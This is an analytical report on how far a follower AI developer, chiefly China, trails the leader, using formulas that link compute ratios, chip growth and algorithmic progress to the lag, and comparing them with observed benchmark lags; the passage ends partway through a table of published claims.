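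Developers in both countries have used Transformers for years, so the switch from LSTMs gives neither an advantage now. A follower today needs to know whether newer methods also save more compute in larger runs, and the evidence is mixed. In the same experiments, several later improvements to the Transformer saved about as much in large runs as in small ones. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models in which the saving does grow with compute, but their estimates of its size differ. One estimates a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. Training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers seems to work badly in very small models, but nobody has measured how its benefits grow with compute.

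Better data may even favour the follower. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. A small model has little capacity to spare, so it gains a lot when developers remove poor text. A large model can learn from a much bigger collection of text and may do worse if its developer filters too strictly. If so, careful filtering is worth more to a follower with small runs than to the leader, which is the opposite of what happened with the Transformer.

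The size of a developer's experiments also affects what it discovers. Forethought argues that a method whose benefits grow with scale is easier to notice in a large experiment, where even a clumsy version clearly beats the old approach. In a small experiment, the same method may look no better than a well-tuned older one. A follower may therefore overlook the most important methods until the leader has shown that they work.

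### Research takes compute too

So far g has been a number that simply applies to everyone. In practice researchers produce it, and they need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this into a model borrowed from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that a developer uses for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much faster research goes with more compute, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles down to λ / β times the growth of E. Writing x for the factor by which experimental compute grows each year,

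g = x^(λ/β)

If experimental compute growing 5× a year (x = 5) goes with methods improving 3× a year (g = 3), then λ / β is 0.68. A developer whose experimental compute grew only 2.9× a year, the rate at which training compute for the largest Chinese runs grew up to January 2025, would improve its methods about 2.1× a year.

In the model, if a follower learns nothing from the leader and has a tenth of its compute for both experiments and training, and both sides' compute grows fivefold a year, the follower's methods improve as fast as the leader's but stay 4.8 times (10^0.68) less efficient. Together with the tenfold compute gap, this leaves the follower 48 times behind in effective compute. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the follower lags by 17 months.

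This is the same as the hardware-only lag, whatever the values of λ and β, because an isolated follower repeats the leader's history and reaches each level when its compute matches what the leader had at that level. With equal growth rates, then, the lag should lie between ten months for a follower that has all of the leader's methods and 17 months for one that has none. Only distillation, or something like it, would reduce the lag below ten months.

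The effect is larger if the follower's compute stops growing. The fixed-hardware lag of 25 months assumes that methods keep improving threefold a year. In this model, an isolated developer with a fixed amount of experimental compute improves more and more slowly, because each idea is harder to find than the last. If it started at a rate of threefold a year, a tenfold gain would take about four years with β = 0.5 and eight years with β = 1. An embargoed follower could still close the gap in 25 months, but only by using other people's methods.

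The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues observe that OpenAI's compute and the length of the software tasks its models can complete have both grown at steady rates, and they infer that if compute grew half as fast, task length would too. They also checked part of the model on two AI model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at several sizes. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both, as the model requires, but many other models of progress would require the same.

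The strongest assumption is that compute, not the number or quality of researchers, limits research. In an alternative version, research depends on both, so a follower with plenty of skilled researchers would keep improving its methods without new chips, though more slowly.

Poor access to chips can also waste researchers' time. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that DeepSeek released its V4 model much later than planned because the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei's chips, and eventually went back to Nvidia's. Counting chip-equivalents would not have revealed this delay.

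### How a slower rate makes the lag grow

When both sides' methods and compute grow at the same rates, the follower stays the same number of months behind. If its methods improve more slowly than the leader's, the lag gets longer every year. Let g₁ be the leader's algorithmic rate and g₂ the follower's, with compute growing by k and h as before. The follower's lag in reaching the level that the leader will have s years from now is

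lag = (ln R + s × (ln k + ln g₁ − ln h − ln g₂)) / (ln h + ln g₂)

The bracket is how much the gap in effective compute grows each year, on a logarithmic scale. Dividing by the follower's growth rate converts the gap into time. The table assumes that R = 10 and that both sides start with equally good methods. Compute grows fivefold a year on both sides, and the leader's methods improve threefold a year.

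| Follower's algorithmic rate (g₂) | Lag behind the leader's present level | Lag behind the leader's level in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 9 months | 6 months |
| 3× | 10 months | 10 months |
| 2.5× | 11 months | 14 months |
| 2× | 12 months | 18 months |
| 1.5× | 14 months | 26 months |

Today's lag alone would barely distinguish a follower at 3× from one at 2×, but three years later they would be eight months apart. The 4× row needs some caution, since a follower that is faster only through copying will slow down as it runs out of things to copy, and its lag will stop shrinking before it reaches zero.

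The lag grows faster still if the follower's compute also grows more slowly. With compute growing 4.8× a year for the leader and 2.9× for the follower, the lag grew by 2.8 months a year when they shared their methods. If the follower instead had to rely on its own research, at the 2.1× a year that Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, the lag would start at 15 months and grow by almost six months a year.

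Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which allows a similar calculation for two individual developers. If the leader's methods improve threefold a year, a follower doing research at 1/1.9 of the leader's speed would improve its methods about 1.8-fold a year. If the leader starts with 3.5 times the follower's compute (R = 3.5) and both increase their compute fivefold a year, the lag would start at seven months and grow by nearly three months a year.

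The lag might not keep growing. Parrack's figure compares two developers at the same level of capability. Once the leader is ahead, it has to look for harder ideas, while the follower can still find easier ones. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this eventually makes the two rates equal again if both sides' compute grows equally fast. The lag then stops growing when it reaches the hardware-only lag, which is a little over nine months for R = 3.5 and h = 5. The table's steadily growing lags therefore describe either the first few years after a follower loses access to the leader's methods, or a follower whose compute keeps growing more slowly than the leader's.

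### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI. Ho thought in April 2026 that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A developer with more chips can run more of these systems, so its compute advantage also gives it more research labor.

The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers shows how this might work. Suppose that research input is half compute and half labour, and that AI systems take over the labour and grow in number in line with effective compute. Better methods then provide more researchers, who find still better methods. If λ / β is 0.68 and compute grows by a factor of x, methods would improve by a factor of x^1.04 instead of x^0.68. With compute growing fivefold a year, methods would improve 5.3× a year instead of threefold.

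How this affects the lag depends on whether the methods spread. If the follower gets them immediately, its lag falls from 10.2 months to 8.4, because the compute needed to match the leader's present level now drops faster. If it gets none of them and has to automate its own research, it still repeats the leader's history 17 months later, but the leader's effective compute would now be about 109 times the follower's, compared with 48 times when people did the research.

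The lag would grow while the leader had automated its research and the follower had not. If the leader's methods improved 5.3× a year and the follower's 3×, with no sharing between them, the follower would fall another two and a half months behind each year. Automation could also reduce sharing. Many methods now spread because researchers change employers, publish papers and talk to each other, and an AI system that works inside one company does none of these things unless the company allows it.

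Some researchers think automated research could speed itself up even without new chips, if each improvement in methods boosted research by more than enough to offset the next idea being harder to find. Ho's earlier review for Epoch AI found estimates on both sides of that threshold. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out in their main model by assuming that compute is the only limit on research. If the most valuable methods pay off only in larger training runs, a shortage of chips would also slow an automated laboratory, and the leader's larger stock of chips would matter even more.

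## How error in the rate becomes error in the lag

Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips, this means a lag of 12 months, with an 80% interval of 7 to 40 months. The ends of the interval differ by a factor of 25 for the rate but only about six for the lag. Even so, the follower could catch up within a year or take more than three.

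### From the rate to the lag

A faster rate always means a shorter lag, so an analyst can put the ends of an interval for g straight into the formula. If there is a 10% chance that g is below 2, there is a 10% chance that the lag is longer than 40 months. The median rate likewise gives the median lag.

| Algorithmic rate (g) | Halving time | Fixed-hardware lag at R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 40 months |
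| 3× | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 20× | 2.8 months | 9 months |
| 50× | 2.1 months | 7 months |
| 200× | 1.6 months | 5 months |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, which converts to a lag of 15 to 40 months. MIRI's forecast of 20×, with an interval of 2× to 200×, converts to a lag of 9 months, with an interval of 5 to 40. MIRI's fastest plausible rate is more than 30 times the report's, but the resulting lag is only ten months shorter. The longest lag is the same for both because both have 2× as the slowest rate.

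Halving times are easier to convert because the lag at R = 10 is always 3.32 halving times. The first interval that Ho and colleagues published, roughly 5 to 14 months, gives a lag of 17 to 47 months. Their later interval of 2 to 22 months gives 7 to 73 months. The lag has the same proportional uncertainty as the halving time. The later interval looks much wider as a yearly factor, about 1.5× to 64×, so a reader who sees only those factors could easily overestimate the lag's uncertainty.

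Whitfill and colleagues report ln g directly, so the lag is ln R divided by their figure. They estimate ln g at 1.265 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614. For a tenfold gap, ln R is 2.303, which gives a lag of 22 months, with an interval of 8 to 41 months.

### Why the slow rates matter most

The fixed-hardware lag is proportional to 1 / ln g. When the rate g is close to 1, ln g is close to zero, so a small error in g causes a large error in the lag. This sensitivity falls as g increases, so a 10% error in g changes the lag by about 14% at g = 2 but by only 4% at g = 10.

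The lower end of the interval for the rate therefore deserves much more care than the upper end. Raising the fastest plausible rate from 50× to 200× a year shortens the shortest lag by two months, while lowering the slowest from 2× to 1.5× lengthens the longest lag by 28 months, from 40 to 68. If Whitfill's objection to the 2024 study held at face value, and the true rate were only about 1.1× a year, the lag would be more than 20 years.

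When g is close to 1, rounding it can greatly change the lag. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the LLaMA 2 models to estimate g at 4× a year, with a 95% interval of 1× to 10×. The lower bound is rounded from about 1.3×. At that bound, better methods add 0.05 capability units a year and the compute effect k is 0.20, so ln g is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. At 1.3× the lag is about nine years, but at exactly 1× the compute requirement would never fall, and a follower with no new chips would never catch up.

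Because of this shape, the lag at the average rate differs from the average lag. If rates of 2×, 10× and 50× are equally likely, the average rate is about 21×, which gives a lag of 9 months. The average of the three lags (40, 12 and 7 months) is 20 months. The median rate, 10×, gives a lag of 12 months, which is also the median of the three lags, so the median is a safer summary than either average.

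With a continuous distribution, the average lag may not exist. Ho's best guess of 10× is halfway between 2× and 50× on a logarithmic scale, so a bell curve for ln g fits his numbers. That curve gives a one in 20 chance that g is below about 1.3, the value at which the lag is almost ten years, and a one in 30 chance that it is below 1, which would mean that methods were getting worse. Nobody believes that, so an analyst has to cut the curve off somewhere above 1, and the average lag then depends mostly on the cutoff chosen.

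Tadepalli avoids this by using a distribution in which ln g is always positive. His median for ln g is 0.92, with a range of 0.42 to 2.02. At R = 10, that would give a median lag of 30 months, a range of 14 to 66 months, and an average of about 33. These lags are only a rough guide to training because his rate comes largely from the cost of running models, but they show how much the long tail depends on the assumed curve. His curve and the bell curve fitted to Ho's numbers both allow rates below 2×, but only the bell curve gives any real chance of a lag of decades.

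The lag also depends on how long a slow rate would last. MIRI's interval is a forecast for a single year, but the lag reaches 40 months only if methods improve just twofold a year for more than three years. If they improved twofold in the first year and tenfold a year after that, the follower would need only 20 months. Long lags are therefore much less likely if a twofold rate would last only one bad year. They remain possible if researchers have been overestimating the long-run rate, as Whitfill's objection suggests they might have.

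### Which input to measure better

Pilz and Khan's 80% interval for the ratio between the top five developers on each side was 6 to 18. To compare this uncertainty with the uncertainty about the rate, take the logarithm of the lag formula:

ln(lag) = ln(ln R) − ln(ln g)

The compute ratio and the rate are now in separate terms. If their errors are independent, the variance of ln(lag) is the sum of the two terms' variances. Both intervals are 80% intervals, so if the errors have roughly the same shape on this scale, each variance is proportional to the square of its interval's width.

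| Input | 80% interval | Logarithm of its logarithm | Width | Width squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio (R) | 6 to 18 | 0.583 to 1.061 | 0.478 | 0.229 |
| Algorithmic rate (g) | 2 to 50 | −0.367 to 1.364 | 1.731 | 2.995 |

Dividing 2.995 by 0.229 gives 13, so the rate contributes about thirteen times as much variance as the ratio. This figure is rough, partly because 10× is closer to the top of the rate's interval than to the bottom on this scale. The rate would still contribute about four times as much variance as the ratio if its range were narrowed to 2× to 6×, or if Ho's interval stayed the same and the ratio could be anything from 3 to 14, the full spread of the published estimates.

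If the rate g is exactly 10 and only the ratio R is uncertain, the expected lag is 9 to 15 months. If R is exactly 10 and only g is uncertain, the range is 7 to 40 months. Adding the uncertainty in R moves each end of that wider range by less than a month. More accurate chip counts would therefore barely narrow the estimate of the fixed-hardware lag until researchers have a better estimate of g.

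Tadepalli reached a similar conclusion about a different question, whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or human researchers. He ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for six uncertain inputs, and progress accelerated in 49% of them. He calculated that knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs exactly would together remove 24%. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

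### What chip growth does to the range

New chips limit how long the lag can be, because ln h is added to ln g and keeps the sum well above zero however slow the rate is. With h = 5, the lag cannot exceed the hardware-only lag of 17 months. Rates of 2× to 50× then give a lag of 5 to 12 months, compared with 7 to 40 months without new chips, and the rate contributes only about three times as much variance as the ratio.

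Errors in g and h may also cancel. Whitfill and colleagues estimate how fast models' effective compute has grown from the length of the tasks they can complete, then subtract the growth in physical compute to get ln g. Suppose an analyst using this method believes physical compute grew fivefold a year and calculates g = 3. If it really grew fourfold, g should have been 3.75. Both 5 × 3 and 4 × 3.75 equal 15, so the growing-hardware lag is 10 months either way. The fixed-hardware lag changes from 25 months to 21. The errors cancel fully only if the follower's compute grows as fast as that of the models in the data.

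The narrower range has the disadvantage of depending on a forecast of the follower's chip supply. At g = 3, the lag varies only from 10 to 11 months across Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6× for the largest training runs, but that interval describes what the leading developers did in the past, and growth can change quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

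| Follower's compute growth (h) | Lag at g = 2 | Lag at g = 10 | Lag at g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no new chips) | 40 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1.2× | 32 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 2× | 20 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 3× | 15 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 5× | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |

If h falls from 5 to 2, the estimated lag widens from 5–12 months to 6–20 months. Nearly all of the change is at the upper end, because a follower whose methods improve quickly hardly needs the new chips.

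China would probably need foreign chips to double its compute every year. In a Hudson Institute piece, David Feith cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. If a B300 is worth 2.5 H100s, as a B200 is, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. China had about 1.5 million at the end of 2025, counting alleged smuggling, so Huawei's output alone would multiply the national stock by only 1.1 to 1.3 in a year. Faster growth would have to come from imports, smuggling or rented chips. A single developer could also increase its compute faster by taking a larger share of the country's chips.

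Much of that supply depends on American policy, since China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia, as Blablová and Rahman report. On 15 November 2026 the US export-control agency, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese companies had been getting up to a quarter of their computing power from chips abroad, most notably in Malaysia.

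If the rule deprived China of a quarter of its compute, R would rise from 10 to 13.3. At g = 3 and h = 5, this would add only 1.3 months to the lag. If the rule also slowed compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year (h = 2), the lag would rise from 10 months to 17. It's too early to tell how much growth will slow, and Chinese companies may find other suppliers. But an analyst who raised R and left h at 5 might miss most of the rule's effect.

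### When the formula may be wrong

Besides being uncertain about the values of g, R and h, an analyst may be unsure which formula describes the follower, and better estimates of g will not settle that. The table applies several versions of the formula to a tenfold compute ratio. The new-chips case assumes fivefold growth a year, and the follower without the leader's methods is the isolated follower in Whitfill and colleagues' model of research.

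| Follower's situation | Lag at g = 2 | Lag at g = 10 | Lag at g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips, up-to-date methods | 40 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| New chips, none of the leader's methods | 17 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| New chips, methods six months late | 14 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| New chips, up-to-date methods | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| New chips, up-to-date methods, and distillation that cuts the compute needed threefold | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |

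Even if researchers knew that g was exactly 10, the lag could be anywhere from 4 to 17 months. To narrow that range, an analyst would need information that trend lines fitted to old models don't provide: whether the follower is getting chips, how quickly it learns the leader's methods, and whether it can train on the leader's outputs.

It would be more useful to report the lag for each of these cases, and say what evidence would distinguish them, than to average them into one estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks a follower with plenty of new chips is equally likely to have all of the leader's methods or none of them. At g = 10, the two lags are 7 and 17 months, so the average of 12 months would be off by 5 months in either case.

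The value of g may also depend on the size of the run, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. According to Tadepalli's breakdown of the results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gains from 2012 to 2023 multiply to 6,930-fold at the scale of the largest runs, but only a factor of about 2.6 is independent of scale.

A 6,930-fold gain over 11 years is 2.2× a year, which gives a fixed-hardware lag of 34 months. A 2.6-fold gain over the same period is 1.09× a year, which gives a lag of about 26 years. A follower with no new chips would be somewhere in between, since it could adopt new methods but not make its runs larger. Ordinary error bars around 2.2× would not account for this problem, because calculating them means assuming that the same rate applies to everyone.

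### How to report a lag

A useful lag estimate includes an interval, the formula behind it and the date of the compute ratio. For example: "With a compute ratio of 10 in late 2026, a rival that gets no new chips would need 7 to 40 months to match the leader's current best model (80% interval, median 12). This uses ln R / ln g, with g between 2 and 50." An analyst who expects the rival to keep buying chips could add that the range is 5 to 12 months if its compute grows fivefold a year and 6 to 20 months if it only doubles. Both ranges use the same interval for g but treat h as known, so they are too narrow as forecasts.

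Without the formula, readers may use a lag to answer the wrong question. Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency gives an American lead of six to nine months and a compute ratio of about seven, but no calculation connecting the two. At g = 3, the fixed-hardware lag for a ratio of seven is 21 months, yet a reader of the essay might conclude that sevenfold more compute gives a lead of six to nine months, and that a complete chip embargo would leave China that far behind.

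The assumed growth in compute matters just as much. If China's compute grows threefold a year (h = 3), a ninefold ratio gives a hardware-only lag of exactly two years, so Parrack's phrase "multiyear lead on compute" is right at that rate or below. At fivefold a year, the lead would be only 16 months.

The ratio needs a date because it can change within a year. Up to January 2025, the largest training runs grew by 4.8× a year outside China and 2.9× a year in China. If those rates continue, the ratio rises by about two-thirds every year, and using a year-old figure underestimates the fixed-hardware lag by 5.5 months at g = 3. A sudden change in policy can make a figure out of date much sooner. For example, an estimate of China's compute from October 2026 may include chips in Malaysia that China can no longer access because of the November rule.

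## Predicted lags compared with observed lags

In the most direct measurements, Chinese models are seven or eight months behind American ones. With a tenfold compute ratio and fivefold yearly growth in the follower's compute, the formula gives a lag of ten months at g = 3 and seven at g = 10, so its predictions are roughly right. Some published lags are only two or three months, which is too short for a tenfold ratio at any plausible rate of algorithmic progress. However, most of these are lags between closed and open models, rather than between American and Chinese ones.

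### How far behind Chinese models are

From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over this period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on benchmarks from five domains and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Like Epoch AI, CAISI calculates a model's capability score from which tasks it can solve. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds that a model will solve a given task.

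V4 Pro has a much shorter lag on other tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking skills, reports that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and puts V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. V4 Pro's estimated lag therefore ranges from two to eight months, depending on the tests.

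It is also unclear whether the lag is changing. AISI found that the lag on hacking, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that neither the compute gap nor the capability gap had changed much overall. He thought the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, and quoted Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, who said it may be widening.

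### Why a gap in points is not a lag

In the same month as CAISI's test, Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), which called this near parity. A 2.7% gap and an eight-month lag can both be correct, because the lag also depends on how fast the leader's score was rising.

That pace can change a lot. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 eight and a half months apart, and they differ by about eight points on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has since moved faster. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An eight-point gap was worth more than eight months at the earlier pace but less than four at the later one. (Epoch AI revises its scores by a few points as new results come in, so both paces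 are approximate.)

Scores also rise in jumps, when a leading developer releases a new model. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open model was 31 points and 93 days behind the leader on another Artificial Analysis index, and the best American open model was 45 points and 177 days behind. The extra 14 points corresponded to 84 days, almost as many as the first 31 points.

### Why open models are a different comparison

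Those two lags come from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters. For each major open model, Raschka measured the time between its release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The lag on release day understates how far behind the follower usually is, because the follower has just improved. An average over many days matches the formula better, since the formula assumes that both sides improve smoothly.

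Epoch AI calculated such an average for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. But Epoch AI counted an open model as level if it was ahead in just 5% of resampled versions of the test data. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months.

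Lags on particular skills are often longer. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry applied the index to cybersecurity in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed model had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores are based on only a few tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

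Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, a group that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models, a gap of 0.8 doublings. Closed models took 5.5 months to double their task length, so open models lagged by 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4 months.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presented Mozilla's result as a lag between China and the United States. That is reasonable only while the best open model is Chinese and no closed Chinese model is better, which was roughly the case in spring 2026. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, released the same day, scored 150.2. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models closed. If so,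 measuring only open models would make China look further behind than it is.

Between January 2023 and October 2025, open models trailed by an average of three months on Epoch AI's index, while Chinese models trailed by seven months over much the same period. One reason for the difference is that some of the best open models were American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was 71 days behind at release by Raschka's count.

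The best American open model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind. Export controls do not limit how many chips Amazon can buy, so its lag presumably reflects how much it chose to spend on the model and when it started. The compute ratio between countries cannot explain a lag like that.

Trends in these lags have also been poor predictors. In June 2026, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on one index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin had already warned against relying on one index. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months.

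### Running the formula backwards

An analyst can also start from an observed lag and calculate the growth rate it implies. If the lag is L months, rearranging the growing-hardware formula gives

g × h = R^(12/L)

A follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute and trails by seven months must be increasing its effective compute 10^(12/7)-fold, or about 52-fold, each year. Dividing that figure by h, the yearly growth of its physical compute, gives the yearly growth due to algorithmic progress. The table shows the results for h between 2.9, the growth of the largest Chinese training runs up to January 2025, and 5, the growth of the largest runs worldwide. It uses compute ratios of 10, for the top developers on each side, and 3.5, for Parrack's comparison of individual labs.

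| Lag | An example of a lag this long | g × h at R = 10 | g at R = 10 | g × h at R = 3.5 | g at R = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Open models on private tests | 22× | 4–7× | 5× | 1.1–1.8× |
| 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | 32× | 6–11× | 7× | 1.3–2.3× |
| 7 months | Average for Chinese models (Epoch AI) | 52× | 10–18× | 9× | 1.7–3× |
| 4 months | Average for open models in early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 1,000× | 200–340× | 43× | 9–15× |
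| 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 10,000× | 2,000–3,400× | 150× | 30–52× |

The seven- and eight-month lags are credible at either compute ratio. At R = 10, they imply rates of algorithmic progress around Ho's best guess of 10× a year. At R = 3.5, they imply about 1.3× to 3× a year, close to the estimates from text prediction and small experiments. We therefore can't tell from the observed lags whether algorithmic progress is fast or slow without knowing which ratio is right.

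A three-month lag at R = 10 is not credible as a measure of algorithmic progress, because it would require a rate at least 40 times the top of Ho's interval. At R = 3.5 the rate would be 30× or more, which is near the top of that interval. But if the follower gets the leader's methods three months late and its compute grows fivefold a year, the formula gives a lag of more than three months however large g is. So either a follower only three months behind was already working on similar methods, or the test doesn't measure the whole gap.

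Short lags also give less precise estimates of growth, because a small error in the lag changes the estimate more. At R = 10, changing the lag from three months to four cuts the implied growth from 10,000× to 1,000×, while changing it from seven to eight cuts it only from 52× to 32×. Different tests disagree about the lag by well over a month.

R should also be the ratio on the day the leader reached the level in question, which for a seven-month lag is seven months ago. If the ratio has been growing by two-thirds a year, as training-run trends up to January 2025 implied, a ratio of 10 today was about 7.5 then. Using the earlier ratio lowers the implied growth from 52× to 31×.

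### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

Comparing two particular models avoids some of these problems, because it uses the compute of each training run instead of the compute ratio between countries. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 are the best-known pair. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, which is the time from the release of o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024 to the release of R1 on 20 January 2025.

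Epoch AI labels its estimate for R1 (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) "confident". It guesses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little extra compute to turn it into a reasoning model.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that DeepSeek needed a tenth of the compute after 130 days. Any growth in DeepSeek's own compute is already included in the size of its run, so the comparison gives g alone:

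g = 10^(365/130) ≈ 640

A 640-fold improvement in methods per year is implausible, and the figure depends heavily on Epoch AI's guess at how much compute o1 took. The rate would be 29× a year if o1 took a third as much compute as Epoch AI guesses, and 14,000× if it took three times as much.

The dates may be misleading too. If most of o1's compute went into GPT-4o, o1's efficiency mostly reflects the methods OpenAI had when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and came out in December 2024. V3 scores slightly higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, so the compute needed to match GPT-4o fell twelvefold in seven and a half months, a rate of about 55× a year. That is still very fast, but close to the highest rates researchers have estimated for catch-up progress.

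R1 is also an unusually favourable example for the follower. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release. A rate calculated from that point will overstate how fast followers usually catch up.

The size of R1's final run is also a poor measure of DeepSeek's total resources. AI Futures Project notes that early reports put DeepSeek's training spending at $6 million, while later analysis put the real cost nearer $1.6 billion. It attributes DeepSeek's success partly to a large purchase of chips just before export controls took effect.

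### Why a lag can be shorter than predicted

At R = 10, g = 3 and h = 5, the formula predicts a lag of ten months, three months longer than the lag Epoch AI observed. The simplest explanation is that followers catch up faster than the assumed threefold a year. Setting g to 20, as MIRI forecasts, would give a lag of exactly six months. Distillation could also account for the difference, since training on the leader's outputs would only have to halve the compute a follower needs.

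Another possibility is that the ratio between training runs is smaller than the ratio between chip stocks. Epoch AI's speculative estimates are 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which came out the following month. For that ratio of 4.4, the formula predicts a lag of six and a half months at g = 3. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Qwen3-Max with only 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its ratio to GPT-5 is 16, which gives a predicted lag of 12 months. Ho also notes that each side's best models are not always those with the most training compute.

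Tuning to well-known tests could make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This difference greatly changes the rate of improvement in methods that the formula gives for an observed lag. With R = 10 and h = 5, a five-month lag implies that methods improve 50-fold a year, while a nine-month lag implies about fourfold. The paper compares open models with closed ones, so the effect may differ for Chinese models as a group.

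The last explanation is that the leader has better models than it has released. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so a lag counted from the release is four months shorter than one counted from the announcement. Epoch AI and Raschka warn about this. Followers can hold models back too, so the measured lag is too short only if the leader holds its models back longer.

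Each of these explanations could account for an observed lag of seven months instead of the predicted ten, but they imply very different outcomes if the follower stopped getting new chips.

| Explanation | What would produce an observed lag of seven months | Lag with no new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Faster catch-up | Methods improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 12 months |
| Distillation | Training on the leader's outputs halves the compute needed | 17 months |
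| Smaller gap in training runs | The relevant ratio is about 5, not 10 | 17 months |
| Benchmark tuning | The true lag is ten months, but tuning hides three of them | 25 months |
| Unreleased models | The true lag is ten months, but the leader waits three months longer to release its models | 25 months |

A single observed lag cannot show which row is right, because the formula alone has three unknowns. More than one explanation probably applies. Private tests could help separate them by exposing tuning to public ones. It would also help to see what happened if the leader cut off access to its models, since the lag would grow towards ten months only to the extent that distillation had been shortening it.

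The observed lag may be longer than predicted, not shorter. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between leading labs, the formula predicts a lag of 5.6 months at g = 3 and h = 5, compared with the seven or eight months observed. A delay of three and a half months in getting the leader's methods would account for the difference.

### Published claims about the American lead

Several writers have drawn policy conclusions from the compute gap. Their estimates of the American lead range from three months to two years, partly because they have different situations in mind.

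| Source | Compute ratio | American lead | Policy supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5 | 3–6 months through 2028 | Enforce chip controls |
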